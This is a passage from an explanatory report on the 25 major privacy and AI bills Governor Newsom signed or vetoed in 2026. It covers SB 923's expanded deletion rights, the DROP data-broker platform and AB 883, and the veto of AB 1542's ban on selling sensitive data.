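# The 25 major privacy and AI bills on Governor Newsom's desk in 2026: 22 signed, three vetoed

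## Which bills did Newsom sign and veto, and who counted them?

California's legislature passed many bills on privacy and artificial intelligence (AI) at the end of its 2026 session, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to act on them. An article in the National Law Review, a US site for legal news and analysis, counted 25 major bills, of which Newsom signed 22 and vetoed three. The 22 new laws cover the deletion of personal data, lawsuits over website tracking, insurance records, children's use of social media and chatbots, software that helps employers fire people, AI in hospitals, and the labelling of AI-made content. The vetoed bills would have banned most sales of sensitive personal data, regulated AI in psychotherapy, and added rules for software that advises health professionals on patient care.

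California's laws reach further than most states' because so many of the largest technology companies are based there. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) gives the same reason for their effect on the global industry. A company that sells nationally may also find it cheaper to follow California's rules everywhere than to build a separate product for the state, as the compliance-training firm VinciWorks argued in *California’s AI rulebook just got bigger. The world is watching*. The federal government was leaning away from such rules that month. While Newsom was deciding on the bills, heads of AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a plan that favors self-regulation, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

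### How a California bill becomes law

Bills that begin in the Assembly are labeled AB, and those that begin in the Senate are labeled SB. Both houses must pass a bill before it goes to the governor. Bill numbering continues throughout the two-year session, so a bill with a low number, such as SB 354, can reach the governor in the same month as AB 2561.

The 2025–2026 session ended on August 31, 2026. Some of the 25 bills cleared the legislature a few days earlier. Lawmakers approved a data deletion bill, SB 923, on August 27 and a bill on tracking lawsuits, SB 690, on August 28, according to *California State Legislature Passes Package Of Privacy Bills As Session Concludes* on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. Dozens of other privacy and AI bills passed on the last day, according to WilmerHale.

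The governor then had 30 days to sign or veto each bill. A bill he neither signed nor vetoed would become law without his signature, according to the blog Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026).

Newsom often attached a letter to his decision. A veto message explains why he rejected a bill. He can use a signing message to express doubts about a bill he has approved or to ask the legislature for a follow-up, but the message does not change the law. He wrote signing messages for SB 690 and for both workplace surveillance bills on the list, AB 1331 and AB 1883.

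New California laws usually take effect on January 1 of the following year unless the bill sets another date, as the law firm Wiley noted in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). Most of these laws therefore start on January 1, 2027, but some start earlier or later. SB 1000, which widens an existing law on AI transparency, took effect immediately. The limits on automated firing in SB 947 begin on July 1, 2027, and insurers have until July 1, 2028 to prepare for SB 354.

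### The 25 bills and their dates

| Bill | Subject | Governor's action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 690 | Private lawsuits over website tracking | Signed Sept. 30 |
| SB 923 | Right to have businesses delete personal data | Signed Sept. 27 |
| AB 883 | Deletion deadlines for data brokers | Signed Sept. 27 |
| AB 2246 | Design of online services that children are likely to use | Signed Sept. 10 |
| AB 1709 | Addictive platform features for users under 16 | Signed Sept. 10 |
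| AB 1856 | Age information from operating systems | Signed Sept. 10 |
| AB 2561 | Software that undoes a user's privacy settings | Signed by Sept. 30 |
| SB 354 | Insurers' handling of personal data | Signed by Sept. 30 |
| SB 867 | Toys with built-in companion chatbots | Signed Sept. 10 |
| SB 1119 | Protection of minors who use companion chatbots | Signed Sept. 10 |
| AB 1609 | Customer service chatbots at large businesses | Signed by Sept. 30 |
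| SB 1000 | Which AI providers the AI Transparency Act covers | Signed Sept. 30 (date inferred) |
| AB 2713 | Access to data on where online content came from | Signed Sept. 30 (date inferred) |
| SB 947 | Automated decisions to discipline or fire workers | Signed Sept. 30 |
| AB 1883 | AI surveillance of workers, including their emotions | Signed Sept. 30 |
| AB 1331 | Monitoring in workplace bathrooms | Signed Sept. 30 |
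| AB 1979 | AI doing clinical work reserved for licensed staff | Signed Sept. 30 (date inferred) |
| SB 503 | Bias in software that supports clinical decisions | Signed Sept. 30 (date inferred) |
| SB 1111 | Digital replicas of real people | Signed Sept. 30 (date inferred) |
| SB 1050 | Computer-generated performers in advertisements | Signed by Sept. 30 |
| SB 813 | Independent organizations that assess AI systems | Signed Sept. 9 |
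| AB 1405 | State registry of AI auditors | Signed by Sept. 30 |
| AB 1542 | Sale and sharing of sensitive personal information | Vetoed by Sept. 28 |
| SB 903 | AI in psychotherapy | Vetoed by Sept. 30 |
| AB 2575 | Health providers' use of decision-support software | Vetoed by Sept. 30 |

SB 813 became law on September 9, the earliest known date for any of the 25 bills, according to Mondaq's copy of the WilmerHale review. Its companion bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, also became law well before the deadline. Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* listed both as signed, along with the five children's bills, while most of the other AI bills were still undecided.

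On September 10 Newsom held his first signing ceremony of the season, in front of the Golden Gate Bridge, and gave it over to children's safety online. All five of the children's bills in the table date from that day, as Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws* confirms. (Anyone who looks up AB 2246 in the WilmerHale review will find it misprinted there as "AB 226", an unrelated number.)

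The next large batch came on September 27. The Governor of California's official list for that date, *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 9.27.2026* (2026), includes AB 883 among dozens of bills on subjects from carpet recycling to pest control. WilmerHale gives the same date for SB 923. A day later, Allison Grande reported the AB 1542 veto for the legal news service Law360 in *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* (2026).

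Newsom left most of the workplace bills until the last day. His office announced them in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), alongside measures on health care, AI transparency and deepfakes. He also signed SB 690 on the last day he could, according to Legal 500's *The Privacy Bills That Are Becoming Law In California* (2026).

Five dates in the table are inferred from that September 30 announcement, in which the governor's office summarized new laws by subject. Four of the summaries closely match bills in the table. For instance, a law against bias in clinical decision tools fits SB 503, and one on likeness rights fits SB 1111. The fifth match is less certain. The office described a law ensuring that doctors can use their own professional judgment alongside clinical decision tools, which is probably AB 1979, although the description also sounds much like AB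 2575. *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, from the payments news site PYMNTS, groups AB 1979 with the other new laws and describes it in terms similar to the office's, while the National Law Review and WilmerHale both list AB 2575 as vetoed.

### Where the number 25 comes from

The figure of 25 comes from the National Law Review article, a guide for businesses that ends with a list of compliance tasks. No state office keeps a list of "major privacy and AI bills", and the article gives no criteria for calling a bill major. Its list is useful for a reference work because it includes nearly every bill that law firms wrote about that autumn, but several other authors chose different sets of bills.

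Wiley's September 4 summary covers 26 bills. It omits AB 1856, on age information, and SB 354, on insurance, and includes three bills that are not among the 25: SB 951, on notices of layoffs caused by automation; AB 2, on social media companies' liability for injuring children; and SB 574, on lawyers' use of generative AI. VinciWorks cited an account of the session with 24 bills, eight on privacy and 16 on AI. The 25 include nine on privacy and 16 on AI. VinciWorks also mentioned broader tallies of around 30 AI-related bills and attributed the gap to different definitions of "AI-related."

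Sources count the bills at the September 10 ceremony differently because they were written for different audiences, not because any of them is mistaken. CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026), from a nonprofit newsroom that covers state politics, counted 13 bills at the event. One law firm's article on Mondaq presented five of them as the children's privacy laws. Another, *California Passes Suite Of Bills Advancing Child Online-safety Push*, presented a package of four, which included AB 2 and neither of the chatbot bills.

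Importance doesn't easily explain some of the omissions from the 25. The list leaves out SB 951, which binds employers across the economy. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's main labor federation, praised that bill in the governor's announcement along with three bills that are on the list. The list also omits AB 2, which Newsom signed on September 10 with the other children's bills, AB 2025, on AI-altered pictures of real estate, and several narrower measures. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation 8.22.2026* (2026) shows that one of these narrower measures, AB 1651, on AI and the State Bar, was already law on August 22, before the session ended. PYMNTS reported another, AB 1159, which keeps education technology companies from using student data to build AI models.

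Newsom also vetoed SB 1130, a bill against secret recording with smart glasses, on September 30, but the list of 25 omits it. The Associated Press reported the veto in *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (2026). SB 1130 was a privacy bill in the ordinary sense, and it drew national coverage. Adding SB 1130, SB 951 and AB 2 to the list would give 24 signed out of 28, with four vetoes. The share signed would hardly change, but the count of three vetoes is true only of this selection of bills.

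### How the result compares with the rest of the session

The 25 bills were among the 1,160 that lawmakers sent Newsom in 2026, according to CalMatters. He signed 1,040 and vetoed 120, the San Francisco public radio station KALW reported in *Newsom signs more than 1,000 bills as he ends his final term*, and those two figures add up to the CalMatters total. He vetoed about 10 percent of all bills and 12 percent of the 25. A single decision changes the rate for the 25 by four percentage points, so the difference isn't meaningful, and privacy and AI bills fared about as well as bills in general.

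Newsom vetoed a larger share of privacy and AI bills in 2025. In *California 2025 legislative wrap-up*, David Botero, a fellow at the International Association of Privacy Professionals, counted 16 that passed that year. Newsom signed 11 and vetoed five, or 31 percent. Across all subjects that year, he vetoed 123 of 917 bills, about 13 percent, according to figures CalMatters got from the lobbyist Chris Micheli. Botero and the National Law Review may have chosen their bills differently, which weakens the comparison between years, but the drop from 31 percent in 2025 to 12 percent in 2026 is large enough that it probably reflects a real change.

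Part of the explanation may be that in 2026 the legislature revived some ideas Newsom had rejected and made them milder. SB 947, for example, covers discipline and firing, while a bill of the same name that he vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes.

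Micheli, who teaches at the McGeorge School of Law, told CBS News for *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* that 63 percent of the bills introduced in 2026 reached the governor, compared with an average of about 45 percent over three decades. Newsom's second and final term ends in January 2027, when most of these laws take effect.

### The law behind the privacy bills

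Several of the privacy bills change or build on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which the legislature passed in 2018 and voters expanded in 2020. The act gives California residents, whom it calls consumers, the right to ask to see the personal information that a business holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, and tell the business to stop selling it.

The act does not bind everyone who holds data. It applies to for-profit businesses that operate in California and meet at least one of three conditions:

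- annual gross revenue above $25 million, a threshold that the state adjusts for inflation (it rose to $26.625 million in January 2025);
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year;
- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The act does not apply to a neighborhood bakery with a mailing list, or to most nonprofits and government agencies. It also exempts some data because federal law already governs it, including financial information under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That exemption is one reason insurers needed a separate bill, SB 354.

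The CCPA defines "personal information" broadly, as any information that identifies a particular person or household or that someone could reasonably link to one, directly or indirectly. A name and address qualify, and a browsing history or a phone's identifying number can too, even with no name attached. The law gives extra protection to "sensitive" personal information, which includes precise location, health data, biometric data, financial account details, racial or ethnic origin and religious beliefs. Consumers can limit some uses of it. The vetoed AB 1542 would have gone much further. Mondaq's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* points out that the existing rules for sensitive data remain in force after the veto.

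Two state bodies enforce the CCPA. The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, writes the detailed rules under the act, investigates businesses and can fine them through its own administrative process. It also enforces the Delete Act, the state's law on data brokers, which are companies that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The Attorney General can take a business to court for civil penalties. CalPrivacy also sponsored SB 923, meaning it proposed the bill and campaigned for it, to close what it called a loophole in the right to deletion.

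### Who may sue

If a business ignores a person's rights under the CCPA, that person can complain to either of these bodies but usually cannot sue. The act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. Lawyers call the right to sue under a statute a private right of action, and whether a bill should include one is among the most contested questions in privacy law.

The main argument for private lawsuits is that an agency has limited staff and must choose its targets, while a law that anyone can invoke doesn't depend on the agency's budget or on who is in office. Businesses object that lawyers can bring weak claims in bulk, because settling often costs less than winning in court. This objection is strongest when a statute sets damages in advance. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 wiretapping law, allows $5,000 per violation without proof that the plaintiff suffered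 a loss, so potential damages grow quickly for a website with thousands of visitors.

The 2026 laws narrow private parties' right to sue in some cases and expand it in others. SB 690 ends private plaintiffs' right to bring one kind of CIPA claim against websites and apps, leaving it to the Attorney General. SB 1119, on companion chatbots, gives children who suffer actual harm, and parents acting for them, a new right to sue. WilmerHale found no other bill in its review with such a right; the rest leave enforcement to state agencies, the Attorney General or both. AB 2246 comes closest, since it lets a child void certain contract terms that resulted from a design feature. AB 2, which is not among the 25 bills, makes a large social media company liable for up to $1 million in enhanced damages when parents prove in court that its negligence harmed their child.

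## What personal data can Californians now have deleted?

From January 1, 2027, Californians can have a business delete personal information it bought or received from others, as well as information they gave it themselves. SB 923 makes this change to the CCPA. AB 883 speeds up a separate process, in which people use a state website called the Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) to send one request to every registered data broker. Under both laws, people can't have some data deleted, including public records and anything a business needs for certain permitted purposes. The vetoed AB 1542 would have acted before any deletion request, by banning most sales of sensitive data. SB 354 deals separately with insurers.

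### The gap in the old right

The CCPA originally gave consumers a right to have a business delete the personal information it had collected *from* them, but businesses often hold much more. A retailer may collect a few details from a customer, buy demographic data and purchase histories from data brokers, and use the combined profile for marketing and pricing. Senator Josh Becker, who introduced SB 923, described this practice in a statement included in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 923 (Becker)* (2026). Under the old wording, the retailer could legally delete only what the customer had supplied and keep the data it had bought.

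This gap affected only deletion. CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) pointed out that businesses already covered third-party data when consumers asked to see it, correct it or stop its sale. A customer could correct a mistake in a profile the retailer had bought but could not make the retailer delete the profile. CalPrivacy also warned that hackers could still steal the data that businesses kept after a deletion request.

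### What SB 923 changes

SB 923 closes the gap by adding two words to the statute. The right now covers personal information a business has collected "from or about" the consumer, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' bill database (2026).

SB 923 lets a business keep a record of a deletion request, plus the minimum data it needs to stop deleted third-party information from coming back. Otherwise, a retailer that deleted a customer's data could buy the same profile again a month later without knowing that the customer had objected. This is usually called a suppression record, and it might contain little more than an email address and the date of the request. The business may not use that data for anything else. The CCPA's regulations already allowed businesses to keep a record of a request for this purpose, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *California SB 923 Expands CCPA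 Deletion Rights* (2026), but the statute now explicitly allows it for third-party data.

A business that receives a valid request must also tell its service providers and contractors, which handle data on its behalf, to delete their copies. It must pass the request on to every third party it sold the information to or shared it with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. These existing duties now also cover purchased data.

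Eight older exceptions survive. A business can refuse to delete information that it reasonably needs in order to:

- complete a transaction, honor a warranty or recall, or provide something the consumer asked for or would expect;
- protect security and integrity, which includes preventing fraud;
- find and repair errors in existing functions;
- exercise free speech or another legal right, or protect another consumer's free speech;
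- comply with the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a state law on government access to electronic data;
- carry out public or peer-reviewed research to which the consumer gave informed consent, if deletion would seriously harm the research;
- use the information internally in ways that fit the consumer's expectations and the context in which the consumer provided it;
- comply with a legal obligation.

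The exception for internal uses probably does little to help companies keep purchased profiles, because it depends on the context in which the consumer provided the information, and the consumer never provided a purchased profile. The security exception may matter more, since a company that buys data to detect fraud has a fair argument for keeping some of it, although the amount must be proportionate to that purpose.

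A business still has 45 days to act on a request, and it can take another 45 if it needs them and tells the consumer within the first 45 days.

SB 923 also changes how people submit requests to online-only businesses. These businesses could previously offer just an email address, while most others had to offer at least two methods, including a toll-free telephone number. From January 1, 2027, online-only businesses that deal directly with consumers must offer a web form or portal as well as an email address (National Law Review, 2026). The form or portal must also accept requests to see and correct data.

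### An example: the retailer and the purchased profile

Suppose a customer has a loyalty account with a retailer. The retailer has also bought a data broker's profile of the customer, which includes an estimated income and likely interests. The table shows what happens when the customer asks the retailer to delete everything.

| Data | Request made in 2026 | Request made from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
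| Loyalty account | Retailer deletes it | Retailer deletes it |
| Order history | Retailer deletes it, apart from records it needs for a warranty or a legal duty, for example | Same as in 2026 |
| Purchased profile | Retailer may keep it and use it | Retailer deletes it, unless an exception applies |
| Record of the request | Retailer may keep it | Retailer may keep it, with the minimum data needed to block the profile's return |
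| The broker's own copy of the profile | Not affected; the customer can use DROP if the broker is registered | Same as in 2026 |

The broker's copy remains because the retailer has to pass deletion requests on only to companies it gave data to, and this data came from the broker. A customer who made a request in 2026 would benefit from making another in 2027.

Even a retailer that means to comply can miss the purchased profile. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *California SB 923* (2026) describes a retailer whose system links a customer's email address to a loyalty account and to an identification number from the company that sold the profile. The marketing department uses those links to choose whom to target, but the deletion software searches by email address alone. It deletes the loyalty account and reports success, but the profile stays in use because it is filed under the seller's number.

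If the deletion software first erases the table that connects email addresses to the seller's numbers, the retailer may lose its only way to find the profile. Lowenstein Sandler recommends listing all of a customer's identifiers at the start and deleting the connecting tables last.

The firm's test is whether a company that can find a profile for marketing can also find it for deletion. That is a sensible standard, but a company that searches too widely may delete another person's data. If only a home address links a customer to a profile, for example, the profile may belong to someone else in the household. SB 923 doesn't specify how certain a match must be, so each business has to choose a method and be ready to defend it.

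The maximum administrative fines under the CCPA are currently $2,663 per violation and $7,988 per intentional violation, and the next inflation adjustment is due in January 2027. CalPrivacy may treat each unfulfilled request as a separate violation, according to Lowenstein Sandler. A company whose flawed search unintentionally mishandled 1,000 requests could then be fined up to about $2.7 million.

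### Who supported and opposed SB 923

CalPrivacy sponsored the bill, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), Oakland Privacy and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse supported it. Supporters argued that people who ask a company to delete their data expect it to delete all of it. Oakland Privacy added that the change could save companies work, since sorting records by source takes longer than deleting everything about a person.

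The California Chamber of Commerce, the California Bankers Association, the technology trade group TechNet and nine other business associations opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. They wanted to let a business comply by no longer using a person's data for non-exempt purposes, instead of deleting it. Colorado gives companies that choice for third-party data, according to Fox Rothschild. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected the idea because voters had approved deletion and the right to stop sales as two separate rights. Thieves can also steal data that a company keeps but no longer uses, which is a practical reason to prefer deletion.

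The associations also objected to publishing an email address for requests, because criminals collect such addresses and send fraudulent messages to them. They asked to let businesses choose between an email address and a web form. The committee replied that some businesses would then continue to offer only email, which would defeat the purpose of the change. Lawmakers could have met both concerns by requiring only a web form, but the final law requires a web form and an email address.

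The strongest argument for SB 923 may be that other states already had similar rules. Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey require companies to delete non-exempt data about a person regardless of where it came from, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). A national company that already honors deletion requests in those states should need few new procedures for California.

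The Assembly committee supported closing the gap but listed others that would remain. The CCPA doesn't count "publicly available" information as personal information, and it defines that term broadly enough to include much of what companies copy from websites. SB 923 also gives people no new rights against the small businesses and nonprofits that the CCPA doesn't cover.

### How DROP works

A CCPA request goes to one business at a time. That is little help against data brokers, because most people don't know which brokers have their data. The Delete Act of 2023 therefore required CalPrivacy to build a single place to send requests. CalPrivacy explains the process in CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) and its later CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026):

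1. **Residency check.** A system that the California Department of Technology runs confirms that the person lives in the state. DROP stores only the result.
2. **One request.** The resident enters details such as a name, email address and phone number. Optional entries include a car's identification number and a phone's advertising ID, a code that advertisers use to recognize the device.
3. **Hashing.** DROP immediately turns the entries into scrambled codes, a technique called hashing. The same entry always produces the same code, so a broker can look for matches without seeing the details of people it has no record of.
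4. **Matching.** Each broker downloads the codes, hashes its own records in the same way and compares the two. It must first put its records into a standard format, because even a stray hyphen would change the code.
5. **Deletion or opt-out.** If the codes match, the broker deletes the person's non-exempt data. If several people share the matching detail and the broker can't tell them apart, it must stop selling or sharing their data instead.
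6. **Status report.** The broker reports one of four results: deleted, exempt, opted out of sale, or record not found. Until then, the resident sees the request as pending.

A person needs to make only one request, because a broker that later acquires new data about them must delete that too. Even a broker that found no match must keep the codes and check new records against them before selling the data.

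DROP does not cover information that people gave a broker directly, according to Fox Rothschild. To have that information deleted, people have to ask the broker under the CCPA. The Delete Act also excludes companies to the extent that certain federal credit reporting and financial privacy laws cover them.

Residents could file deletion requests from January 1, 2026, but brokers did not have to start processing them until August 1. According to National Law Review's *CALPRIVACY REMINDER* (2026), CalPrivacy gave brokers until October 29 to finish their first full cycle. Someone who filed on the first day could therefore have waited almost ten months for a broker to act.

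Many people signed up once processing drew near. *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*, a presentation to CalPrivacy's board (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026), reports more than 345,000 requests by July 15. By early October the total was over 550,000, about 1.4 percent of the state's population, and more than 650 brokers had registered.

CalPrivacy reported in October that at least one broker had deleted data for 99 percent of users, and that at least 100 brokers had done so for 70 percent. These early figures are encouraging, but they rely on brokers' own reports. A hundred brokers is only about 15 percent of those registered. Many of the others may have had nothing to delete, and some had not finished their first cycle, so the figures can't show how much data remains.

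### Penalties for data brokers

A broker that fails to register faces a fine of $200 a day, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers*. The fine for failing to delete data is $200 a day *for each request*. A broker that ignored 5,000 valid requests for 45 days would face $45 million in fines, according to Mondaq's *California’s DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026). The penalty formula has no overall cap.

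The cases so far have been much smaller. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists three orders against data brokers in August 2026, all involving registration:

- LocateSmarter, an Iowa company, must pay $116,490. It registered late and made people supply part of their Social Security number before they could opt out of the sale of their data. This was the first case against a broker under both the Delete Act and the CCPA, as CalPrivacy (2026) announced.
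- Cybba, a Boston advertising company that sells location and browsing data, must pay $52,400 for failing to register by the 2025 deadline, according to CalPrivacy (2026).
- SalesIntel, a Virginia company that offers more than 200 million professional contacts, must pay $36,400 for registering late, according to CalPrivacy (2026).

The LocateSmarter total combines amounts under both laws. It includes $30,600 for late registration and a $6,000 registration fee, according to Mondaq's *California's DROP-Era Enforcement Begins* (2026). The remaining $79,890, for the CCPA violations, is exactly 30 times the $2,663 maximum, so the agency probably counted 30 violations.

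None of these orders punished a broker for ignoring a DROP request, because the first 45-day processing period had not ended by August 27, the date of the latest order. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* mentions a letter in which some in the industry asked CalPrivacy to limit enforcement during DROP's first year.

CalPrivacy's board raised the annual fee for registered brokers from $6,000 to $9,500 for 2027 to cover staff, infrastructure and residency checks, according to White's *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*. Ben Isaacson of the consulting firm In-House Privacy told the board that fines on unregistered brokers should cover those costs instead.

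### How AB 883 shortens the wait

Under the original Delete Act, brokers must check DROP at least once every 45 days and process the requests they find within another 45 days. AB 883 cuts both periods to 30 days, according to Hunton's *California Amends Data Broker Law* (2026). The change takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The longest wait occurs when someone files a request just after a broker has checked the system. Suppose a broker checks DROP on March 1, 2027, and a resident files a request later that day. The broker must check again by March 31 and delete the data by April 30, which is 60 days after the request. Under the periods that AB 883 replaced, the broker could have waited until April 15 to check and until May 30 to delete the data, which is 90 days after the request. Brokers must also repeat the deletion every 30 days instead of every 45, which leaves less time for newly acquired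 data to build up.

CalPrivacy still has to update its detailed rules to match. It published proposed regulations on November 13, 2026, and will accept comments until January 6, 2027, according to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* (2026). The proposal would require brokers to search all their records and systems for matches, which would address the kind of weakness seen in the retailer's email-only search. The proposal also sets out how independent auditors would check brokers' work. The Delete Act requires these audits every three years from 2028, and they should provide better evidence than brokers' own status reports.

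### What AB 883 does for elected officials and judges

AB 883 also responds to violence against public officials. In June 2025, a gunman killed Minnesota state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband and wounded a state senator and his wife. Police found the names of 11 registered data brokers in the suspect's car, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026). The committee also cited at least 310 threats against California judges and other bench officers between 2020 and 2025.

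From July 1, 2027, state and local bodies must tell elected officials and California judges that they can use DROP. The Secretary of State will notify state officials, for example, and the Judicial Council will notify most judges. Officials and judges still have to file their own requests, which brokers handle on the same 30-day schedule as everyone else's.

An earlier version of AB 883 would have made deletion much faster for officials and judges. Public bodies would have sent lists of them to CalPrivacy, and brokers would have had 10 days to delete the listed people's data, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026). Lawmakers dropped the lists and the deadline in June, and neither appears in the final text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 883* (2026).

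Officials and judges still have special protection only in how the law is enforced. The Attorney General, a county counsel or a city attorney can sue a broker on behalf of an official or judge whose data it failed to delete. A court can order the broker to comply and to pay damages and legal fees, with punitive damages if the violation was willful. The June version of the bill would also have let officials and judges sue for themselves, but the final law does not.

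Californians for Consumer Privacy, which sponsored AB 883, argued that threats to officials and their families discourage good people from serving. CalPrivacy and the consumer group Public Citizen also supported the bill. The Consumer Data Industry Association, a trade group, objected that CalPrivacy already enforced the Delete Act and that a private right to sue for one class of people would produce duplicate litigation. The final text largely addresses that complaint by leaving lawsuits to public lawyers. The association also opposed the 30-day periods because lawmakers had chosen 45 days to match the CCPA, but the 30-day periods stayed in the bill.

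ACLU California Action opposed an earlier version of the bill. The Judiciary Committee thought the June amendments had addressed the group's concerns, although the group had not formally changed its position.

AB 883 may do less for officials' safety than its supporters hope, because brokers can keep information from public records, which may include home addresses. California already bars state and local agencies from posting an elected or appointed official's home address online without permission, but a broker may still have the address from an older record or another lawful public source.

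## Why did Newsom veto a ban on selling sensitive data?

Newsom vetoed AB 1542 on September 27, 2026, because he thought a complete ban went too far and would take the decision away from consumers. The bill would have stopped businesses from selling sensitive personal information, such as health data and precise location, even with the person's consent. The existing rules stay in force, so a business can generally sell an adult's sensitive data until that person tells it to stop.

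Newsom also signed AB 2561, which stops software from undoing a privacy setting without the user's consent. He vetoed SB 1130, a bill on secret recording with smart glasses, but it is not one of the 25 major bills counted here.

### What counts as sensitive, and what counts as a sale

The CCPA's list of sensitive personal information covers much more than health, location and financial data. It includes sexual orientation, and Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, a staff memo to CalPrivacy's board, also mentions Social Security numbers, immigration status, genetic data and the contents of messages.

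A business "sells" personal information by disclosing it for money or anything else of value, so a swap of customer data can be a sale. "Sharing" means only disclosing information for advertising that targets people based on what they do across different companies' websites and apps, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Newsom vetoes bill that would require browser developers to implement*. Sending data to a contractor that only works for the business, such as a hosting company, is normally neither selling nor sharing.

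Companies outside medicine and banking also hold sensitive data. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1542 (Ward)* (2026) mentions Tonal, which makes home gym equipment and says it may collect data about a user's pregnancy. It also cites a Mozilla Foundation review of 25 car brands, in which Nissan said it could sell information about drivers' sexual activity and health diagnoses. These statements show what the companies allow themselves to do, but they don't prove that either company sold such data.

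The evidence on location data is stronger. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against four large data brokers over location data that showed people's visits to sites such as medical clinics and places of worship. Mahoney's memo names the brokers as Gravy Analytics, Mobilewalla, X-Mode and InMarket. Hackers later claimed to have stolen a large amount of data from Gravy Analytics, including records of people's precise movements.

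### What people can do today

The current statute gives adults a right to opt out, though some summaries describe it as requiring consent. A business must notify people that it may sell or share their information, and it can then do so until they object. After that, it needs their consent to resume selling.

By contrast, a business can't sell the data of children under 16 unless they opt in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Vetoes Opt-in Privacy Right For All Minors’ Data* (2024).

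People have a separate right to limit how a business uses and discloses their sensitive information. After such a request, the business may use the data only to provide what an average customer would expect and for a few other purposes, such as security. The right doesn't apply to sensitive data that a business collects or processes without aiming to infer characteristics about the person.

The CCPA also limits sales even if the consumer doesn't object. A business may handle personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. An unexpected sale of sensitive data might break this rule, but a regulator would have to investigate and make that case against each company.

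Opting out should become easier on the web after January 1, 2027, when AB 566 takes effect, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The 2025 law requires browsers to let people send every site they visit a signal not to sell or share their data. Because the law applies to browsers, it may do little about data that phone apps collect.

### What AB 1542 would have banned

The final text of AB 1542, which GovBuddy's *AB 1542* (2026) reproduces, would have barred businesses from selling sensitive data to third parties or sharing it with them. The ban also covered the service providers and contractors that work for those businesses. It had two exceptions:

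- **Disclosures the consumer directs.** A business could still pass on data when a customer used it, or told it, to do so intentionally. The CCPA already excludes these disclosures from its definitions of selling and sharing, so this exception mostly made an existing rule explicit.
- **Business credit reporting.** A commercial credit reporting agency could still sell a person's Social Security number, but only to identify that person's relationship to a business they own.

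The bill would also have stopped requiring businesses to disclose, when they collect sensitive data, whether they sell or share it. Technology Law describes this as removing the notice requirement for sensitive information altogether, but the final text still required businesses to tell people which categories they collect and why.

Suppose a weather app asks for a user's precise location to show a local forecast, then sells the phone's location history to a data broker. The history shows the phone at a fertility clinic on several mornings and at the same house every night, so a buyer could probably work out whose phone it is. The table is for a case where the CCPA covers the app and its rules for sensitive information apply to the data.

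| Situation | Present law | Under AB 1542 |
|---|---|---|
| An adult user has never objected to sales | App may sell the history if it has given notice and the sale is proportionate | App may not sell it |
| The user has opted out | App may not sell it unless the user later consents | App may not sell it |
| The user agrees to a sale when the app asks | App may sell it | App may not sell it, unless the agreement counts as directing the disclosure |
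| The user is 15 | App needs permission first | App may not sell it |
| The user tells the app to send their location to a taxi company | App may send it | App may send it |
| The app stores the history with a hosting company that works for it | Allowed under a suitable contract | Same as present law |

Granting a phone's location request lets an app use the location, but under either version that is different from agreeing that the app may sell it.

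Today, a user who discovers the sale can opt out of future sales by the app. The broker still has the history it bought, although the user can ask registered brokers to delete it through DROP. AB 1542 would have prevented the original sale.

### Do the governor's reasons hold up?

Newsom supported the bill's objective but said its "categorical ban" was "a step too far", according to Mondaq and Grande. In his veto message, he also warned of "unintended consequences if consumers are removed entirely from the decision process", Legal 500 reported.

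"Categorical" fairly describes how the bill treated consent. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1542 (Ward)* (2026) said the ban would apply regardless of consent. But the bill would still have let businesses collect sensitive data, use it themselves and send it to their contractors.

The boundary between consenting to a sale and directing a disclosure was also unclear. Someone who presses a button to send medical records to a new doctor is clearly directing a disclosure, but someone who accepts $5 a month to let an app send their location to "research partners" might be directing one or only consenting to a sale.

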